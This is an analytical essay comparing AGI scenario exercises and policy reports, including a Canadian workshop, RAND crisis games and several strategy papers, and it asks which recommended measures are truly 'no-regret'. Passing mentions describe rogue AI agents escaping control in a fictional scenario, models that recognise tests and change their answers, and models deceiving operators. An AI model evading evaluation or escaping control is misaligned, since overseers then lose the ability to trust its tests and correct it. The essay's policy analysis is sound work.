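In Hypercompetition, the authors worry that companies with superintelligence will take over governments. They advise governments to bring AI companies under democratic state control before that can happen. In Hyperpower, the authors worry that a small faction will capture whichever institution has the superintelligence, which could be a government. They warn that even the checks and balances of an established democracy may not prevent this, especially if the same faction commands the armed forces.

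These two pieces of advice can be compatible. Under Hyperpower, Cass-Beggs and da Mota recommend favoring whichever developer is most likely to resist a takeover, which in some countries may be the state. That depends on the particular government and company, and Cass-Beggs and da Mota offer no test for deciding.

State control could also bring about the future that the paper warns against. Its discussion of the grid lists nationalization and forced mergers among the things that reduce the number of leading developers. A government that took over its AI companies to prevent a corporate coup might create the single dominant project of the Hyperpower scenario. Antitrust policy would push toward more competitors, but in the Rogue ASI story the careful companies lose the race to reckless ones, so more competition might make that outcome more likely.

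The grid treats the number of developers as an uncertainty, although governments partly decide it. An ordinary payoff table has the same weakness, because it assumes that choosing an option does not change which scenario occurs. Planners who want to score nationalization would need to estimate both how well it works in each scenario and how it changes each scenario's probability.

A similar problem affects the advice to spread control of AI widely. The summary of the workshop's discussions puts "particular emphasis on distributed rather than concentrated control of advanced systems," and one participant observed that the riskiest scenarios were those with superintelligence in the fewest hands. But in Precarious Precipice, part of the danger comes from wide access, because criminals and hostile states have powerful models and somebody might be able to upgrade a widely available one to AGI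 with little extra work.

### What the workshop participants noticed

The report's appendix summarizes what participants said without naming them. There were seven discussions, including separate ones for the company and state versions of Hypercompetition and for an American and a Chinese Hyperpower. Participants saw several of these difficulties within a single scenario, but the appendix records no discussion in which they compared advice across scenarios.

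In the discussion of AI Stall, they worried both about adopting too little AI and about making whole sectors dependent on the same systems. They made recommendations on topics such as the labor market, information sharing and keeping talented staff. They did not recommend wider adoption, the first response that Cass-Beggs and da Mota list for that scenario.

The participants also found state control of companies less attractive than the two authors did. Those who discussed rival companies expected governments to attempt nationalization and considered it a risk because it could cause tension between countries. They recommended antitrust measures and advance agreements on how nationalization would work. Participants who discussed an American Hyperpower mentioned nationalization and a military coup as ways a struggle for the system might play out.

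The clearest disagreement was over the United States. The recommendations for an American Hyperpower included diplomatic and economic sanctions on whoever controlled the superintelligence. In the discussion of a Chinese Hyperpower, which some participants called the worst thing that could happen, several described the United States as Canada's ally and thought shared values would make American control less dangerous. When someone asked what would happen if American politics changed, some suggested Canada should hope to be on the Americans' good side. Canada could hardly plan to impose sanctions on the United States while relying on its goodwill. The report omits this disagreement because it gives a single list of responses for Hyperpower.

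The closing session focused on what the scenarios had in common, such as the need for early warning, incident reporting and archives that would survive an attack on digital records. One participant in the Rogue ASI discussion compared preparation for superintelligence with laws that require wheelchair ramps, which also help people with baby carriages. Looking for what scenarios share is a good way to find measures with wide benefits, but it easily misses measures that would do harm in some of them. The organizers could have checked for such harm with little effort by giving each set of recommendations to people who had just worked on a different scenario and asking them what would go wrong.

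### From conditional responses to a single list

Near the end of the report, Cass-Beggs and da Mota sort the responses into two groups. "No regrets" actions are likely to be useful in most or all of the scenarios, while "necessary bets" matter most in one scenario. An action can therefore count as "no regrets" even if it fails in one scenario. The first of the eleven "no regrets" entries is wide adoption of reliable AI, which may need limits in Precarious Precipice.

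They then argue against the usual practice of carrying out the first group and merely preparing the second. They say governments may need to implement both as soon as possible, because AI may advance suddenly and the stakes are so high. They call the costs of acting now "relatively modest" by comparison, but give no cost for any measure. A government could start on several of the bets together, because many are only preparations, such as drafting an agreement or developing the ability to stop a project. Others are harder to combine, such as promoting rapid adoption by removing regulatory obstacles and setting international limits on the overall level of adoption.

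The executive summary drops the two groups. A small chart pairs each scenario with a brief response, but the six detailed recommendations are not labeled by scenario. They are to limit systems that could help people commit mass attacks, promote reliable AI, identify areas where adoption may need limits, negotiate arms control, build checks and balances, and prevent the development of AGI or superintelligence until the risk is found tolerable through a legitimate process.

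The merger dropped state control of AI companies, so the conflict over it is no longer visible, and it dropped the emergency measures against a rogue system. It also made the advice on preventing superintelligence much stronger. Under Precarious Precipice, governments were to develop the *ability* to slow or pause work on AGI if they judged it necessary. Under Rogue ASI, they were to prepare the cooperation needed to prevent an uncontrollable superintelligence. In the summary, they are to prevent both AGI and superintelligence worldwide until someone authorizes them.

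Cass-Beggs and da Mota's view of the odds may explain this. They consider three of the five scenarios unlikely, and the other two both point toward stopping short of superintelligence. A ban that every country obeyed might also do reasonably well in the three unlikely scenarios. It would sacrifice little if AI progress stalled, and in the remaining two it would prevent a war or a tyranny but forgo enormous economic growth. So the recommendation is defensible, but it depends on a judgment that controllable superintelligence is improbable and on an assumption that a global ban could work. Cass-Beggs and da Mota say they did not limit their proposals to what is politically feasible now, because a crisis can quickly change what governments will accept. An official who disagrees with them about either the odds or the ban's workability has little reason to accept the ban, but would have to read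 well beyond the recommendations to learn that it depends on both.

### The defense that the findings are preliminary

Cass-Beggs and da Mota describe their findings as preliminary and their report as a starting point for more detailed planning, not an authoritative or complete account. This is a fair defense for a one-day workshop, since 30 people could not be expected to test dozens of measures against five futures in that time, and readers can find the conflicts between measures only because the report and its appendix are so detailed. The defense is less convincing for the suggestion that governments implement both groups of measures as soon as possible, because a government would want to know which measures work against each other before it started.

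Later readers also tend to repeat the conclusion without its qualification. In a policy forum in August 2026, Balkan Devlen of the Montreal Institute for Global Security cited the exercise as concluding that governments must prepare now for human-level or superhuman systems within five years. Devlen used it to criticize Canada's new AI strategy, which in Devlen's view treats AI as a matter of industrial policy.

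That strategy, published in June 2026, resembles the advice for AI Stall in seeking to help more businesses and public services adopt AI. The federal industry department (ISED) lists this among the strategy's main aims in its summary, *Overview of Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*. Marijan objected in *Canada's AI Strategy Is Missing a Foreign Policy* that the strategy largely overlooks international and security questions. Da Mota, writing in the same forum as Devlen, described the choice much as Precarious Precipice does, warning that Canada risks weakening human judgment if it commits too much to AI and gives up strategic ground if it commits too little.

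In October the Canadian government published a national security strategy, *The Plan for a Stronger Canada* (Privy Council Office, 2026). It lists frontier AI, great-power rivalry and pandemics among the challenges that Canada must withstand, and commits the government to preparing for "war and other worst-case scenarios." More detailed policies on defense, intelligence, public safety and two other subjects are to follow (da Mota, *Canada's National Security Framework Will Live or Die*, 2026).

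## What crisis exercises reveal about no-regret responses

Unlike participants in the Ottawa workshop, who knew which future they were discussing, players in RAND's crisis exercises often have to advise the president before the cause of the emergency is clear. In an exercise about a massive cyberattack, players wanted to treat China as an enemy if it was responsible and as a partner if a runaway AI was. They described the few measures they would take whoever was responsible as "no-regret". These measures are sensible, but some could do serious harm if officials acted on a wrong suspicion, and all of them respond to the same crisis.

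### How the exercises work

RAND calls the series Infinite Potential and the sessions "Day After" exercises. The format is older than the current interest in AGI. *Strategic Information Warfare* describes an earlier exercise in which researchers led senior security officials and people from the telecommunications and computer industries through an imaginary information-warfare crisis during a regional conflict. The AGI version takes two hours and requires no preparation, so RAND can repeat it with many groups.

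*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes how the exercises work. Ten to 16 players act as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level officials who advise the president on security. A facilitator plays the national security advisor. In turn 1, an expert briefs the players on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world that otherwise resembles the present. The players discuss courses of action that their fictional staffs have prepared, and recommend what the president should do. In turn 2, the crisis has changed, usually for the worse. The players make new recommendations and look back at their earlier ones. Some groups also work backward from the crisis to identify what a government could have done beforehand to prevent it or limit the damage.

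A notetaker records the discussion, and RAND analysts then sort the notes under three headings. Key issues are the judgments on which the recommendations depended, such as who launched an attack. Capabilities are things players wished the government already had, and playbooks are plans they wished somebody had already written. The analysts also include needs that players only implied, so players didn't propose every item on these lists.

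RAND published its first report on the series in October 2025. By then, it had run 52 sessions using nine scenarios, totaling more than 1,400 player hours, according to Rich Girven of RAND. At two hours a session, that averages about 13 players. RAND has since run hundreds of sessions, according to its *"Day After" AGI Games*.

### An attack by an unknown culprit

RAND ran the Robot Insurgency scenario four times over two months in 2025, with 50 players in all. The scenario begins with a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power plants. Twenty-six people die in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. At first the US government does not know who is responsible, but a week later it confirms that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems around the world and taken control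 of factories, and nobody knows their goals.

In turn 1, every group debated who the attacker was and whether China was involved. If it was China, players considered the attack an act of war and wanted a forceful response that would stop China from acting elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad international coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks before the agents spread further.

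Only the response to a Chinese attack conflicts with the other two, although players regarded all three as mutually exclusive. A coalition against terrorists and a joint effort against a rogue AI both need China's help, and a government could probably start asking for it before knowing which of the two it was fighting. It could hardly ask for that help while mobilizing its forces against China.

Either wrong guess about the attacker would harm the United States. If it confronted China over an attack by a rogue AI, it would risk war with a country whose help it needed, while the AI agents kept spreading. If it mistook a Chinese attack for a rogue AI, it might share details of its damaged networks with the attacker and lose time it needed to protect Taiwan.

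A payoff table shows how much the no-regret measures can contribute. The scores are again invented, and "defend" stands for the measures players would take in any case.

| Response | China attacked | A rogue AI attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Defend and confront China | 7 | 0 |
| Defend and cooperate with China | 1 | 7 |
| Defend only | 4 | 3 |

The defend-only option has the highest worst-case score, at 3, and the smallest maximum regret, at 4, so a planner using either maximin or minimax regret would choose it. But it scores three or four points below the best response, whoever the attacker is. The players' no-regret measures are therefore a reasonable choice while nobody knows who attacked, but they do not replace the decision about China.

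Defensive measures may give a government more time to make that decision. If China and a rogue AI are equally likely to be the culprit, the best immediate choice is to cooperate, with an expected value of 4. A government that knew the culprit could score 7 in either case, three points more. But an investigation takes time. If waiting lowers every score by two points, the government ends up with 5, which is still better than guessing. If waiting lowers the scores by more than three points, it should act on its best guess. Defensive measures are most useful here if they slow down the damage during the investigation.

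This helps to explain why players in all four runs wanted the government to invest in identifying the source of AI-enabled attacks quickly. They also wanted to know whether such an attack was deliberate or accidental. The exercise made this easier than it would be in practice, because the facilitators told the players the answer in turn 2. Real investigators might offer only a probability. With these scores, confronting China is better than cooperating only if the probability that China is responsible is above 54 percent. The categories could also overlap. If the agents had escaped from a Chinese laboratory, or if Chinese hackers had released them and then lost control, both "China" and "a rogue AI" would be partly correct, and the players could not simply treat China as either an enemy or a partner.

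### The cost of the measures that players called no-regret

The players listed three measures they would take: harden the computer defenses of critical infrastructure and of military systems such as command and communications, isolate data centers that the attacker might have compromised, and make plans to neutralize dangerous robots, drones and autonomous vehicles. They called these no-regret because they would do them regardless of where the attack came from. The strict definition also counts a measure's costs, for which the players had no estimates.

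Hardening comes closest to meeting the strict test. A water company that can run its pumps by hand is safer from Chinese hackers, terrorists and rogue AI, and remains so even if investigators blame the wrong one. The main drawbacks are the money and engineers' time required and some inconvenience, which could still be too much for a particular project. Players did not know which infrastructure was most at risk, so they fell back on the official list of critical sectors, which covers much of the economy. Protecting everything on that list would cost far more than giving hospitals and power plants reliable backups.

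Hardening also has to happen early. By turn 2, players in all four runs thought the attackers had probably compromised critical infrastructure so badly that it might not easily recover. They wanted backup systems for finance, food and health care, which nobody could build in a week. Officials would therefore have to decide on much of this spending years ahead, when the money could go to other uses and the attack might never come.

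AI-enabled defenses are one kind of hardening whose value depends heavily on who the attacker is. Some players in every run argued that defending against AI-enabled attacks would require them, and wanted plans for developing and deploying them quickly. This makes sense against Chinese hackers. Against a rogue AI, however, officials would be giving another AI system wide access to the networks they were trying to protect, possibly before they understood how the first one had escaped. *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025) recommends integrating AI into cyber defenses *responsibly*, which would be much harder during an emergency than in the years before it.

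Isolating a data center means cutting its outside connections so that nothing running there can spread. If rogue agents are inside, this may be well worth the disruption, and it could preserve copies of them for analysts to study, which players also wanted. But the agents in the scenario had already spread around the world, so isolating American data centers could only slow them down. If Chinese hackers had instead planted their code directly in robots and power plants, isolation might accomplish nothing. Banks and hospitals that relied on the data center would lose service, and the government would have added to the attacker's damage.

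Players expected their emergency measures to have large side effects on the economy and society, and asked for estimates that nobody could give them. Acting without such estimates may be right in an emergency, but it doesn't show that a measure is no-regret. In turn 2, players also considered isolating an infected data center as the mildest of several counterattacks on the rogue AI. The most extreme was using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. It is hard to call isolation neutral about the culprit when its main use is against one of the suspects. Isolation would come closer to no-regret if officials knew in advance which data centers could safely go offline, and could restore service within hours if their suspicion proved wrong.

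For robots, drones and autonomous vehicles, players called only planning no-regret. They were probably right, since planning takes little more than staff time. Carrying out a plan is far riskier. All four groups doubted that the United States could shut down such machines on a large scale. Some players suggested building physical switches into them, presumably because a compromised machine might not obey a command. In two runs, players who discussed how to introduce switches raised concerns about security and civil rights. A switch that lets the government stop every car of a certain model could also let an attacker, whether a state or an AI, stop them all.

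The plan might also depend more than players realized on identifying the attacker. Players pointed out that many robots would be imports, so the government would need help from foreign companies. Chinese manufacturers might help against a rogue AI, but the government could hardly count on them after a Chinese attack. If the plan covered the military's own drones, carrying it out could weaken American forces while players were worried about Taiwan. Officials would need one version for a hostile state and another for a rogue AI.

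Players also disagreed on what civilians should do about dangerous machines. When two groups discussed how the government should communicate with the public, some players wanted something like civil defense, in which people might destroy machines that could be a threat. Others objected that this could wreck equipment needed to end the crisis.

All four groups wanted a private channel to Beijing for discussing rogue AI, set up before any crisis. Players did not put it on the no-regret list, but it may be a better candidate than some of the measures they listed. It would cost little to maintain and be very useful against a rogue AI. If China turned out to be the attacker, American officials could use the channel to warn it or negotiate an end to the attack. Chinese officials could also use the channel to lie, for instance by blaming a rogue AI for their own attack. That is mainly a danger if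 the United States cannot check what it hears, so the channel is worth more to a government that has also invested in attribution.

### Different culprits and different futures

China, the terrorists and the rogue AI are three explanations for the same attack. In each case, the attack has already happened, it took place within about 18 months, and world politics looks much as it does today. A response that works in all three cases works regardless of who or what was behind the attack. It may not work in other AGI scenarios, which may include a pandemic, an economic collapse or a long period in which nothing dramatic happens.

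*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) helps separate these two claims. It divides AI crises into four classes (loss of control, concentration of power, biological threats and cyber threats) and varies three features within each. For cyber threats, the features are whether someone intended the outcome, whether few or many people have access to the capability, and whether the AI acted by itself or with human approval. Each feature has two possibilities, which makes eight versions of a cyber crisis. China, terrorists and a rogue AI correspond roughly to three of them. A measure that did well in all eight would be robust to attribution, but planners would have to test it in the other classes before calling it robust across futures.

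Robot Insurgency also shows that the boundaries between classes matter. By turn 2, the cyberattack has become a loss of control, a class whose features include whether AI has begun to improve itself repeatedly. Players did not face an opponent that became more capable every week. If they had, isolating data centers might have been much more urgent, and effective network defenses might have become useless within days.

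In RAND's Viral Uplift exercise, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a global pandemic, while several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten runs with 119 players. Better protected networks would help hospitals keep working, but isolating a data center or stopping robots would not help people already infected. The players' top priority was better biological surveillance and early warning, which would not have helped in Robot Insurgency.

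Biological surveillance may still be closer to no-regret than most of the Robot Insurgency list. Early warning helps doctors whether a new disease came from an AI model, an ordinary laboratory or an animal, so the system would be useful even if AI stopped improving. It would have to be worth its price, and too many false alarms could lead officials to ignore it or to close schools and borders unnecessarily. But planners can estimate these drawbacks from experience with ordinary outbreaks, and they have no comparable experience with rogue AI.

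Other choices in Viral Uplift depended on assumptions about the threat. Players debated whether to restrict AI models or to concentrate on the people who might misuse them. Restricting commercial models would probably hinder an amateur more than a government with its own model, and could also slow medical research. Players also debated whether AI was a game changer for biological weapons or only a force multiplier. Intelligence agencies can do more of what they already do if AI mainly speeds up existing weapons programs, but agencies that watch known programs will miss most of the danger if AI lets people with little training make a weapon.

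An exercise in Europe shows that a measure can fail even when the culprit stays the same. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials acting as cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. In turn 1, the government could put pressure on FlowGPT's developer. In turn 2, a competitor released an equally capable model with open weights and few safeguards, so anyone could download it and run it on their own computers.

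The officials' proposals for protecting critical infrastructure included restricting access to FlowGPT and simulating attacks on important systems. Restricting access could help in turn 1, but it would achieve little once criminals could switch to the competitor. Simulated attacks would help defenders find weaknesses in both turns. An official who asked only whether a measure worked against every possible group of criminals would have missed this difference.

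### How beliefs about AGI divided players over China

Players in the Two Moonshots exercise knew who was doing what but still disagreed about how to treat China. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of the exercise. In turn 1, US intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In turn 2, a leading American AI company claims to have reached AGI and asks the US government for direct support.

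The disagreement was partly about the size of the first-mover advantage, the benefit of reaching AGI before anyone else. Players who thought it was large wanted a more aggressive response that would have to bypass the government's normal procedures. They were also more willing to consider measures that might help American developers but make a crisis with China more likely.

They also disagreed about which danger was greater. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to hinder Chinese progress or speed up American progress. Those who put more weight on safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China. The two disagreements are connected but distinct. A player could believe both that the first country to build AGI would dominate the world and that nobody could safely control what it had built. That player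 would have equally strong reasons to keep China from winning and to avoid racing.

In Robot Insurgency, better evidence about the attack could have settled much of the argument over China. Evidence is harder to find for the questions in Two Moonshots. Players wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage, and to check technical claims, such as whether China could meet its 12-month deadline and whether the American company had really reached AGI. A government laboratory could test the company's system, but it would have much more trouble determining how long an advantage would last, since that depends on how quickly China could catch up and on what each country did with its system.

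Few of the measures players discussed in Two Moonshots look like no-regret options. To speed up American developers, players often suggested investing capital and relaxing energy regulations. They also looked for ways to give AI companies access to sensitive and even classified government data. These measures appeal to people who fear a Chinese lead, but people who fear AGI itself would expect them to hasten the danger. Testing the company's claim is a much better candidate, because both groups would want to know the result before committing themselves.

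The two exercises also treat relations with China separately, although a real government would have to deal with the consequences of its earlier decisions. Players in Two Moonshots could recommend hindering China's AI program without having to ask for its help later, while players in Robot Insurgency could ask for help without having spent the previous year trying to hinder China. If both crises happened in that order, cooperation against a rogue AI would probably start from a much worse position. A short exercise that starts over each time cannot measure this drawback, which may be one of the largest of an aggressive response.

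### How much the exercises can prove

The Robot Insurgency results come from a small, unusual group of 50 players. Seventeen were current or former government officials, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND or elsewhere. One group consisted entirely of current and former officials, while another had nine junior analysts among its 12 players. RAND invited people who worked on AI or national security, had shown an interest in AI, or were recommended by its own experts, so the players may have taken the idea of a rogue AI more seriously than a real Principals Committee would.

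The design also influenced what players discussed. Smith and colleagues conclude that attribution is a key need, but they withheld the attacker's identity in their scenario and asked players how to deal with that uncertainty. In the scenario, the government was also considering military options against suspected states and a shutdown of digital systems. The players' discussion of attribution, China and shutdowns is therefore not very surprising. Their doubts about whether the government could carry out a shutdown, or knew what damage it would cause, are probably more informative because players were questioning an option the scenario had given them.

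The exercise had no comparison group, because the attacker turned out to be a rogue AI in all four runs and every group reconsidered its earlier advice after learning this. RAND could learn more by choosing the attacker at random. If some groups learned in turn 2 that China was responsible, analysts could see whether they still thought isolating data centers had been right. Smith and colleagues suggest a different variation, in which some players could identify the attacker quickly or would start with better protected infrastructure. That could show whether such investments change players' decisions, if other groups played without them.

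Even a better experiment would show only what players decide, because no real network fails or recovers during it. The exercises are good at revealing that officials lack a plan, a piece of information or the authority to act, but they are much less useful for estimating how well a measure works or whether it deserves its budget. Smith and colleagues are fairly careful about this, describing their findings as an initial view and their list of capabilities as incomplete.

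Other people may be less careful when they cite exercises like these. *The Day After 2* (Lawson, 2026) criticizes AI companies that rehearse for the aftermath of a major cyberattack and warn members of Congress about such an attack. Lawson compares this to 30 years of debate about cybersecurity, in which speakers treated catastrophe as inevitable, assumed that the public would panic, and helped journalists treat an imagined scenario as evidence of a real threat. Parts of this criticism apply to RAND's exercises, although RAND is not its target. In the runs where players discussed public opinion, they initially concentrated on preventing panic. And a statement that "players in every run wanted" some capability can easily sound like evidence that the country needs it.

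Lawson's argument is weaker against the basic idea of an AI hacking computer systems without orders, because AI developers disclosed real cases in the summer of 2026. Those cases make Robot Insurgency more relevant, but they were far smaller than the attack in the scenario. They do not show that a worldwide attack is likely, or that the players' measures would stop one.

### RAND's comparison across scenarios

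Smith and colleagues said that researchers would combine results from different scenarios to find capabilities and playbooks useful in several kinds of crisis. Girven also promised practical recommendations based on a comparison across scenarios. Such a comparison could help show whether the measures on the Robot Insurgency list are robust across different futures or only across different explanations of who or what caused the crisis.

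*Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Shenk, Girven and colleagues, 2026), which RAND published in November 2026, compares two scenarios that are not among the security crises described above. It draws on 26 games that RAND ran between April 2025 and May 2026, some using the Economic Crisis scenario and others the Business and Civil Society scenario. In the latter, players acted as leaders of businesses and civil society groups, according to the summary in Society Speaks' *الإمكانيات اللامحدودة* (2026). Players in nearly every game warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers very quickly, and Shenk, Girven and colleagues conclude that this could overwhelm existing safety nets.

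The agreement across 26 games is interesting, particularly because the players came from government, business and civil society. But both scenarios are about economic and social disruption, so they are only a limited test of a measure that suits both. Stronger unemployment insurance, for example, could help in either scenario but be almost irrelevant to a cyberattack or an engineered virus. RAND does not appear to have published a similar comparison of Robot Insurgency, Two Moonshots and Viral Uplift.

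RAND's analysts could start by using their existing notes to count how many scenarios led players to ask for each capability. But a count, like the closing session in Ottawa, could miss measures that do harm in some scenarios, because players facing a rogue AI may never hear that another group wanted to give AI companies classified data.

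## The recommendations that recur from report to report

Reports about AGI tend to recommend measures similar to those RAND's players asked for during a simulated crisis. They advise governments to test AI models themselves, get incident reports from developers, stop spies from stealing the most capable models, strengthen cyber and biological defenses, rehearse emergencies, coordinate their own agencies and work with allies. The Canadian report by Cass-Beggs and da Mota makes many of the same recommendations. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the reports come from one organization and much of the advice is too general for anyone to oppose.

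### Eight reports compared

Some reports offer a way of thinking about AGI more than a set of measures. Mitre's Senate testimony, based on a paper written with Joel Predd of RAND, describes five problems that AGI might cause: a sudden "wonder weapon", a broader shift in national power, amateurs who learn to make dangerous weapons, AI systems that act independently, and instability during the race to build AGI. Mitre suggested that senators use these problems to judge the next National Defense Strategy. Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, argue that humanity can benefit from AI only if people keep meaningful control over their lives while living alongside it, and if rival powers have a security arrangement stable enough to make that possible. Mazarr and Agachi (2025), in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*,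 set out six archetypal strategies and finish with several no-regret steps as the foundation of a national strategy.

*Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), a joint publication of RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations, concludes that Europe is badly prepared and needs an official plan. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) draws on how the superpowers made their nuclear rivalry more stable during the Cold War. It recommends that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt, so that a rival has less reason to attack it. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) extends the idea of resilience to households, companies and local governments.

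*Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Sullivan and Feldman, 2026), an essay from outside RAND, describes eight possible worlds and names a few priorities that should hold in most of them. Jake Sullivan was President Biden's national security adviser. The website Kritik Bakis reprinted the essay.

| Report | Main recommendations |
|---|---|
| Mitre, March 2025 | Plan for AGI, and judge defense strategy against five problems |
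| Mazarr and Agachi, November 2025 | Build a national AI strategy on several no-regret steps |
| Negele and colleagues, December 2025 | Commission a European AGI preparedness report and finish it within about six months |
| Sullivan and Feldman, January 2026 | Maintain computing power, advanced manufacturing, research, risk management, the spread of American AI abroad, and alliances |
| Federation of American Scientists, January 2026 | Define dangerous capabilities, test models, plan and run war games, share information with developers, create a coordinating office, work with allies |
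| Predd and colleagues, March 2026 | Help people and AI coexist, and build a global security architecture |
| Frelinger and Mueller, April 2026 | Make the AI industry more resilient in order to discourage attacks |
| Jackson, July 2026 | Prepare individuals, companies, infrastructure operators and every level of government for frequent AI accidents |

### Testing models and hearing from developers

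The Federation of American Scientists suggests that government agencies learn to measure what AI models can do and how they fail, with help from outside testers where appropriate. If AI progress stalls, these testers can still tell a ministry whether a product is reliable enough to buy. If the main danger is a rival state, they can estimate how much a model would help that state's hackers. If the main danger is the AI itself, they might catch a model deceiving its operators.

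The tests are least trustworthy in the misalignment scenario. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, warns that AI systems can detect when someone is testing them and change their answers. A model that passes may be safe, or it may only be good at recognizing tests. An official who releases a dangerous model because it passed is worse off than one who had no test and stayed cautious. Government testing can therefore fail the strict definition of no-regret, although an agency that treats a pass as weak evidence should avoid most of this harm.

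Testing also needs people who are in short supply. Negele and colleagues ask what pay, hiring rules and independence would persuade a leading scientist in Silicon Valley to join a European government unit. Some of the people governments hire would otherwise do safety research at AI companies, so hiring them adds to public expertise but reduces the companies' capacity for that research.

The recommendation to build government capacity is usually worded so loosely that almost any effort would satisfy it, even hiring two engineers. A government could instead promise to examine every leading model before release and later publish which dangerous abilities its testers missed, so that others could judge whether the money spent on testing was well spent.

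Developers know things that testers cannot find out in a few weeks, such as how a model behaved during training. The Federation of American Scientists therefore proposes secure channels through which companies can report incidents and worrying behavior "without fear of unclear or punitive responses." Early reports would help whether a criminal misuses a model, a foreign actor steals one or a system escapes its limits. The proposal leaves officials to decide how much protection to offer, since the threat of punishment gives companies a reason to stay silent but a promise not to punish them reduces their incentive to be careful.

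Jackson would also collect reports from the public through a version of "See Something, Say Something", the US campaign that asked people to report signs of terrorism, adapted for AI. Jackson admits that the original campaign's information was of limited accuracy and value. In the AI version, a few important warnings might get lost among thousands of complaints about bad chatbot answers, although AI could help sort the reports.

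### Protecting models and critical systems

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training that determine its behavior, so a thief who copies them can run the model without paying to develop it. Protecting the weights matters most if the model gives its owner a large and lasting advantage. Sullivan and Feldman recommend this protection in scenarios where superintelligence is possible and rivals find it hard to catch up. If breakthroughs are easy to copy, they put more emphasis on preparing the country for AI-enabled attacks, because rivals and criminals will soon have similar systems anyway.

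Securing a model's weights also does not prevent distillation, in which a developer trains its own model to imitate the answers of a better one. A company could lose much of its lead this way through its public website, even if no one stole its weights. IAPS reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google published evidence in February 2026 that Chinese companies were systematically using distillation.

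Strict security slows down a company's own researchers and may keep out independent ones who would notice safety problems. But it is easy to test, because a government can hire a skilled team to try to steal a model's weights.

Cyber and biological defenses protect the targets of an attack, and the RAND exercises showed that their value in different futures depends on the particular defense. Jackson adds several measures that sound practical. Infrastructure operators could keep a way to run their systems without AI. Companies could limit how many orders or transactions an AI agent may make in an hour. Data center operators could develop a way to shut off one customer's AI without cutting off everyone else. At present, they would find it hard to identify a single misbehaving system, so they might have to disconnect a whole building. Shutting off systems selectively would remove much of the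 downside that made isolating data centers a doubtful no-regret measure in the Robot Insurgency exercise.

Jackson acknowledges that manual systems are less efficient than automated ones and that maintaining both costs money. Companies may also underinvest, because even a well-protected firm can suffer when a careless supplier's AI fails. A regulator could test this resilience by asking a power company to run without AI for a day, and fail any company that can't, even if it has a plan for doing so.

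### Planning, coordination and allies

Exercises and written plans probably have the smallest drawbacks of the recurring recommendations. The Federation of American Scientists recommends regular war games about misuse, loss of control, the rapid spread of AI into sensitive areas, and military escalation. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI gives the main reason on its planning page, which is that a government has to develop the tools for a crisis long before the crisis arrives. Planning takes officials' time, and a detailed plan for the wrong emergency can make them slow to recognize the real one. These drawbacks seem small in most futures, provided that somebody funds whatever the plan requires.

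Negele and colleagues recommend an official report before any large program. They argue that mistakes would be very expensive. For instance, hundreds of billions of euros spent on data centers could be wasted if the technology changes direction. They also point out that AGI would affect many areas of policy at once, and that the right response depends on technical details, such as whether progress comes from training larger models or from letting existing ones compute for longer.

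Their model for an AGI report is the 2024 report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank. It influenced debate considerably, but a year later governments and EU institutions had fully carried out only 43 of its 383 recommendations. An AGI report with the same record might change little even if it arrived on time. Negele and colleagues expect preparation for an early AGI to remain valuable even if progress slows. This is plausible for trained staff and faster decision procedures, but much less so for the data centers, which they worry might be wasted.

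The proposed coordinating office would resemble the US National Counterterrorism Center, which combines intelligence about terrorism from many agencies. The Federation of American Scientists describes an office that would bring together intelligence, planning and policy analysis about AI without directing AI development. It could be useful in any crisis whose cause is unclear, because the cyber agency, the health department and the intelligence services might each have part of the explanation. But it would take experienced people away from those agencies, and without authority over them it might mostly add meetings. It is easy to check whether the office has been created, but a better test is how quickly it can give the president an assessment that all the agencies accept.

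Reports that recommend working with allies disagree in substance. American authors see allies as a source of strength. Sullivan and Feldman think trusted partners multiply American capacity and are essential to preventing countries from evading export controls. The Federation of American Scientists wants closer cooperation with countries that matter to the supply of AI hardware, and advises Washington to consult them before taking major action that affects that supply. CNAS (2026), the Washington think tank that published Danzig's study, advises the United States and its allies together on how to compete with China and, where possible, cooperate with it.

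Europeans also worry about the United States. Negele and colleagues ask how Europe should prepare for an American decision to restrict its supply of advanced chips, and whether it should use its control over ASML, the Dutch company whose machines chipmakers need, to secure access. An American official and a European one could therefore both support "deeper coordination with allies" until someone restricted a shipment, even though the American wants to keep control of the supply chain and the European wants a way to resist that control.

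### Jackson's comparison of four levels of AI accidents

Jackson is one of the few authors to consider a single option, resilience, in several futures. The argument starts from the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea that accidents are normal in complicated systems whose parts are closely connected. In technologies such as nuclear power plants, he argued, two small failures can combine in a way that no designer expected. Jackson thinks AI agents will cause similar accidents because companies are adding them to already complicated systems and because agents act faster than people can correct them.

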